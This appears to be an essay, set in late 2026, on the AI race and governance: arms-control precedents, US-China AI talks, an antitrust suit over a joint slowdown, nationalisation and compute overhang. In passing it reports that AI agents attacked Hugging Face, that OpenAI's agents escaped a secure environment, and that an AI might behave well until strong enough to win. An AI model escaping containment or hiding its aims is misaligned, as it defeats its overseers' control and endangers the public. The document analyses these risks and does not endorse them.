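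President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did little, however, to slow the countries that already had the bomb, and the world's stockpile kept growing until it reached about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s. The frontier AI labs of 2026 are more like the countries that already had the bomb than like those that never started a weapons program.

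The ban on biological weapons shows the danger of trusting without checking. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969, while the Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its own. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the Russian government admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992.

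These four cases are also a favourable selection, because they leave out agreements that failed. In the 1930s the major naval powers agreed that submarines should not sink merchant ships without warning, but the United States ordered its submarines to do so within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

AI resembles each case in some way. Like a bomb programme, frontier training needs scarce equipment that inspectors can find. A handful of companies dominate it, as they did the ozone-depleting chemicals, but no substitute for AI offers the same profits, and demand is enormous. Like germ warfare research, dangerous work on AI looks much the same as legitimate work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence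 on ordinary hardware in the long run.

The record therefore gives some support to restraining a few large developers for a limited time, with inspections, while they still depend on scarce chips. It gives much less support to a permanent ban, and almost none to a ban that relies on trust.

### The case for keeping a national lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner argues for racing partly on safety grounds. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicts that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive military advantage and fears that the Chinese government would use it to make its own rule permanent. If the United States has a healthy lead when AI starts to improve itself, he argues, it could use some of that lead to work on alignment and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

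Many American officials share at least the first half of this view. As Rendall and colleagues recount, a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first, and President Trump has declared that whoever wins AI wins. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that American labs must keep their advantage to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. But the administration no longer treats safety testing as an obstacle to winning. By May 2026 it had signed agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) calls a sharp change from racing China without guardrails.

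The Oxford model supports part of Aschenbrenner's reasoning, but the lead that matters in the model is the one over the closest competitor, whatever its country. If OpenAI is a few weeks behind Anthropic, a two-year American lead over China gives neither company time to be cautious. A national lead improves safety only if the government also restrains competition at home, which is a form of steering.

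### Three dangers in one race

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence would expose the United States to three dangers. The United States might lose the race, the race might provoke a war, and whichever country finished first might lose control of the superintelligence it built.

They argue that a race could make war more likely. It would speed up military AI and leave commanders less time to decide in a crisis, perhaps until a weaker nuclear power let a machine make launch decisions. Because nobody can count AI as they count missiles, each side might expect to win a war. If one side's AI suddenly began to improve itself, the other might attack before it was too late. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of war between the United States and China.

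Rendall and colleagues also acknowledge that policymakers may regard superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine a nuclear power bombing another's data centres over something that looks harmless. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues reply that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack, and that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba.

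*The Manhattan Trap* (2024), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that a race to build superintelligence would destroy the security and freedom it was meant to protect. People who want to race assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage and that governments understand this. If so, China has a strong reason to sabotage or attack an American project that is about to succeed. A government in a hurry is also more likely to lose control of its AI. If it kept control, a few officials would hold more power than any democracy's checks were designed to contain. The paper concludes that the United States and China would do better to cooperate, provided each can verify that the other is doing so.

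The argument holds only if both its premises are true. If Chinese leaders don't believe in superintelligence, they won't start a war to prevent it, but they probably won't race for it either, so the United States can be careful. The argument is also weak against someone who expects AI to bring a large but not decisive advantage, as aircraft and computers did. That person has good reason to compete but no reason to accept a serious risk of extinction to win.

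How much risk is worth accepting depends on how bad losing the race would be. Suppose racing cuts the chance of Chinese domination from 30% to 10% but raises the chance of a fatal loss of control from 5% to 10%. An American who considers only her own interests should favour the race if living under Chinese domination would be more than a quarter as bad for her as dying. A Brazilian who would be about equally unhappy under either superpower should oppose it. These made-up numbers illustrate how racing can be prudent for one country's citizens but imprudent for nearly everyone else.

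### Is China racing?

Rendall and colleagues see little public evidence that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people connected to the United States created and promoted almost all of the narrative that China is racing. Many of them work for technology companies that would gain from looser regulation. The United States hasn't consistently behaved like a country in a race either, since it has repeatedly relaxed its controls on chip exports.

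A government can race in secret, so the lack of public evidence that China is racing proves little, and Chinese labs compete hard for customers whatever their government intends. But countries have wrongly believed a rival was racing before. The Manhattan Project began partly from fear of a German bomb. By 1942 Germany had given up any serious attempt to build one during the war, but the Allies learned this only in late 1944, and the project continued anyway. If China isn't racing now, American talk of a race might persuade it to start.

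A country can share some safety research even with a rival it doesn't trust, because no government wants another to lose control of a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues point out that during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about the locks that prevent unauthorised people from using nuclear weapons. Alignment methods are riskier to share, because a dictator or an army could use them too.

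### What Washington and Beijing had agreed by late 2026

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI risk in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Talks resumed under Trump as part of trade negotiations. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the first AI dialogue within those negotiations took place in September. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) notes that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time.

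During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold another dialogue in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). A channel could help in a case like the July attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche points out in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, neither government would have an obvious way to assure the other that it had not ordered the attack. In the same article, the investor Stephen Wu asks what counts as an incident and who will answer on each side.

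Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The agreement goes further than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that it appears in no written statement from the talks. TechRadar notes that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. Trump also said they favoured guardrails on at least a minimal basis. When a reporter asked what "minimal" meant, he replied that they had not gone into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*. At the same summit he said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of the technology.

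UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that the two governments planned their next dialogue for 27 November. Bessent expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. New American restrictions on AI chips had strained relations, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

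These talks may reduce the danger of accidental war. They do much less about the speed of development, because neither government has offered to show the other how fast its developers are moving. Shared testing methods would be a useful start, because inspectors could not verify a speed limit without them.

### Would steering entrench the leading companies?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. In *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024), Ben Horowitz and Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in startups, object that large companies use regulation in this way to keep out small ones. Their firm wants governments to punish harmful uses of AI instead of restricting its development. The writer Cory Doctorow distrusts the companies for other reasons. In his 2023 essay *The Real AI Fight*, he treats the quarrel between people who fear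 superintelligence and people who want to hurry towards it as a distraction from the harm that existing AI does to workers and the public. He argues that both camps accept that AI is about to become enormously powerful, which is what the companies want investors to believe.

Powerful AI is much harder to dismiss as sales talk after a year in which AI proved major theorems and broke into another company's systems. But companies can benefit from warning about a real danger, so their warnings should count for less than evidence that outsiders can check.

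Whether a rule protects incumbents depends on its design. Compliance that costs $10 million a year takes 2% of revenue from a company that earns $500 million, but only 0.03% from one that earns $30 billion. This is a good reason to exempt smaller companies from expensive duties, as California's law does. Requiring every developer to get a licence before training a large model would be more dangerous, especially if existing companies helped to set the standard. A speed limit on the most capable models has the opposite effect, because it holds back the leaders while others catch up. That helps competition but shrinks the leaders' lead, so the limit has to cover the followers too once they catch up.

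### The antitrust suit over a joint slowdown

An agreement among competitors to slow down may also be illegal. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent paying customers across the country. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their allegation that the companies agreed on a slowdown largely on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and the leaders of the other three companies responded in support. The plaintiffs also cite the July statement by employees. They argue that slower progress gives subscribers less for their money.

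Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object if each company decides on its own to slow down, or if the companies ask the government for regulation. Their lawyer says that AI could "kill us all", but argues that private deals between profit-seeking companies are the wrong way to prevent it.

The suit has one strong precedent, a 1978 Supreme Court ruling against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because low bids might lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that competitors can't defend such an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. The plaintiffs' case is weakest on whether the companies made an agreement at all, because saying similar things in public does not necessarily amount to one. Amodei had anticipated the legal risk and used the essay to ask the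 government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations, as CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* notes.

It is reasonable to be suspicious of agreements between companies to slow down, because each company could save a lot of money on computing power while its customers kept paying. A company that wants to slow down may be worried about extinction, its costs, or both. If a legislature sets the limit and outsiders enforce it, the legal problem largely goes away, and it is easier to see whether the companies are spending the extra time on safety.

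### The danger of a government monopoly

If private rivals race and private agreements are suspect, a government could take over the work. Naudé and Dimitri's procurement plan comes close to this if the state becomes the main buyer of AGI and controls what it buys. A single national project would end the domestic race. It would not have to please subscribers and could wait for its safety tests to finish.

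But a public project would also concentrate power. Rulers need soldiers, police and clerks, who might refuse an order, and a government with a controllable AGI would need far fewer of them. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly could empower dictators inside the United States as well as deter those outside it. A public project also might not be careful. If its purpose is to beat China, it has the same reason to skip tests as a company does, with more secrecy and fewer outsiders able to object. Other countries would probably take the project as proof that they were in a race.

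Nationalisation makes the control problem easier only if the project is free to go slowly, and it makes the political problem worse unless several independent bodies share authority over the project. For example, a legislature might have to approve each major deployment, while courts and outside evaluators kept access to the system. An international project would spread authority even more widely, but Rendall and colleagues point out that it would face some of the obstacles that have defeated plans for international control of atomic energy, such as the Baruch Plan of 1946.

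A government can get much of the benefit of owning AI projects by instead inspecting private developers and limiting all of them equally. This leaves several companies developing AI, which is worse for control than a single unhurried project but much safer for everyone who wouldn't be running that project.

### Could preventing small failures allow larger ones?

Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024) that safety measures may increase the danger. They assume that AI will eventually fail, that a more powerful system does more harm when it fails, and that safety measures let developers build more powerful systems before the failure. On these assumptions, safety measures are like equipment that lets a climber who is bound to fall get higher first.

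A simple example shows when they are right. Suppose AI's power doubles every year, from 1 in the first year to 512 in the tenth, and a failure does damage equal to AI's power at the time. The first failure frightens people into stopping AI development for good. If ten years pass without a failure, the danger is over.

| Chance of failure each year | Chance of a failure within ten years | Average damage |
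|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% | almost 100% | 2.7 |
| 30% | 97% | 20.9 |
| 10% | 65% | 44.5 |
| 1% | 10% | 9.4 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 1.0 |

In this example, safety work that cuts the yearly chance of failure from 60% to 10% raises the average damage sixteenfold, because failures come later and do more harm. Further safety work eventually lowers the damage, but it has to bring the yearly chance down to about 0.27% before people are better off than with no safety work.

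The result depends on people stopping after the first failure. If they repair the system and carry on, the damage from every failure adds up, and any reduction in the yearly chance of failure helps. So far developers have mostly carried on. OpenAI resumed its work after the July attack, and in late September Fortune reported that its agents had escaped from a secure environment again and that the company was pausing training for a second time. The argument also weakens if a rule caps AI's power until safety catches up, because developers then can't respond to each safety improvement by building a more powerful system. It applies most strongly to companies that treat each improvement in safety as permission to build something more capable.

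Cappelen and Hawthorne, writing with Simon Goldstein, make a related argument about politics, which Sterri and Skjelbred explain in *Automation and Its Discontents*. The argument is that a ban on dangerous AI research needs public support, and people may not support one until they have seen AI do serious harm. Preventing accidents removes these warnings, so the three suggest that it may be better to let accidents happen and use them to win support for a ban.

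Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to allow serious harm to strangers for a political benefit that might never arrive. They also doubt that this strategy would work. A company can present a small accident as a glitch it has already fixed, while a very large accident may come too late to be useful. An AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to win would give no warning. People who had done nothing to prevent an accident would also lack credibility when they demanded action afterward.

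Their own alternative is to let AI replace workers quickly and then turn the anger of the unemployed into support for a ban, but this has some of the same faults. They admit that mass unemployment could bring authoritarians to power or make more skilled people willing to use AI for terrorism, and that the strategy might backfire if the public learned of it.

The events of 2026 support the claim that accidents change politics. Within three months of the attack on Hugging Face, which killed nobody, employees had called for the tools needed to slow down, six companies had signed the White House Accord and two superpowers had agreed to set up an incident channel. But none of these steps put a binding limit on AI, so a warning without deaths may be too weak to produce one.

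Governments can still get the warnings without allowing the harm. In the United States, pilots have reported near misses to a confidential system since 1976, and investigators learn from flights that landed safely. Incident-reporting rules like California's could do the same for AI. Rendall and colleagues also warn that apparent success in aligning AI could make everyone complacent, as decades without nuclear war have done, and reporting rules would guard against that.

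### Does a pause store up computing power?

Another objection is that a pause would only lead to a sudden jump in AI capabilities later. If developers stop training larger models while factories go on making chips and researchers go on improving methods, the means to build a much more powerful AI pile up unused, which is known as a compute overhang. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) argued that reaching AGI sooner would probably mean a slower and safer takeoff, partly because there would be less spare computing power.

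If computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, and training methods become three times as efficient each year, a lab that restarts after a one-year pause can jump to 4 × 3 = 12 times as much effective computing power as before. Without the pause, the lab would have reached equally powerful AI by then, but it would have built several intermediate models on the way, and people could have learned from each. Sterri and Skjelbred think the sudden release of very capable models after a ban would probably be more dangerous than gradual release and testing, and would put more people out of work at once.

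The objection is strong against a pause that covers only large training runs and lifts every limit at once on a fixed date. It is weaker if companies expect limits to last, because they will order fewer chips. They can also use their existing chips to run existing models, including for safety research, but that won't prevent a jump if they can switch the chips back to training overnight. The best remedy is to raise the limit in steps when the pause ends, with testing at each step. In the example above, a lab allowed to increase its effective computing power twelvefold each year would stay a year behind what its hardware could do.

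That gap has to be policed for as long as it lasts, because the more computing power lies unused, the more a developer gains by breaking the rules. A developer that secretly increased its training compute twelvefold would be competing against rivals that had kept to the limit. An international treaty that controls chips as well as training, like the one Scher and colleagues drafted, reduces this danger. A pause among a few companies doesn't, and the longer such a pause lasts, the more it depends on inspectors who can see what the data centres are doing.
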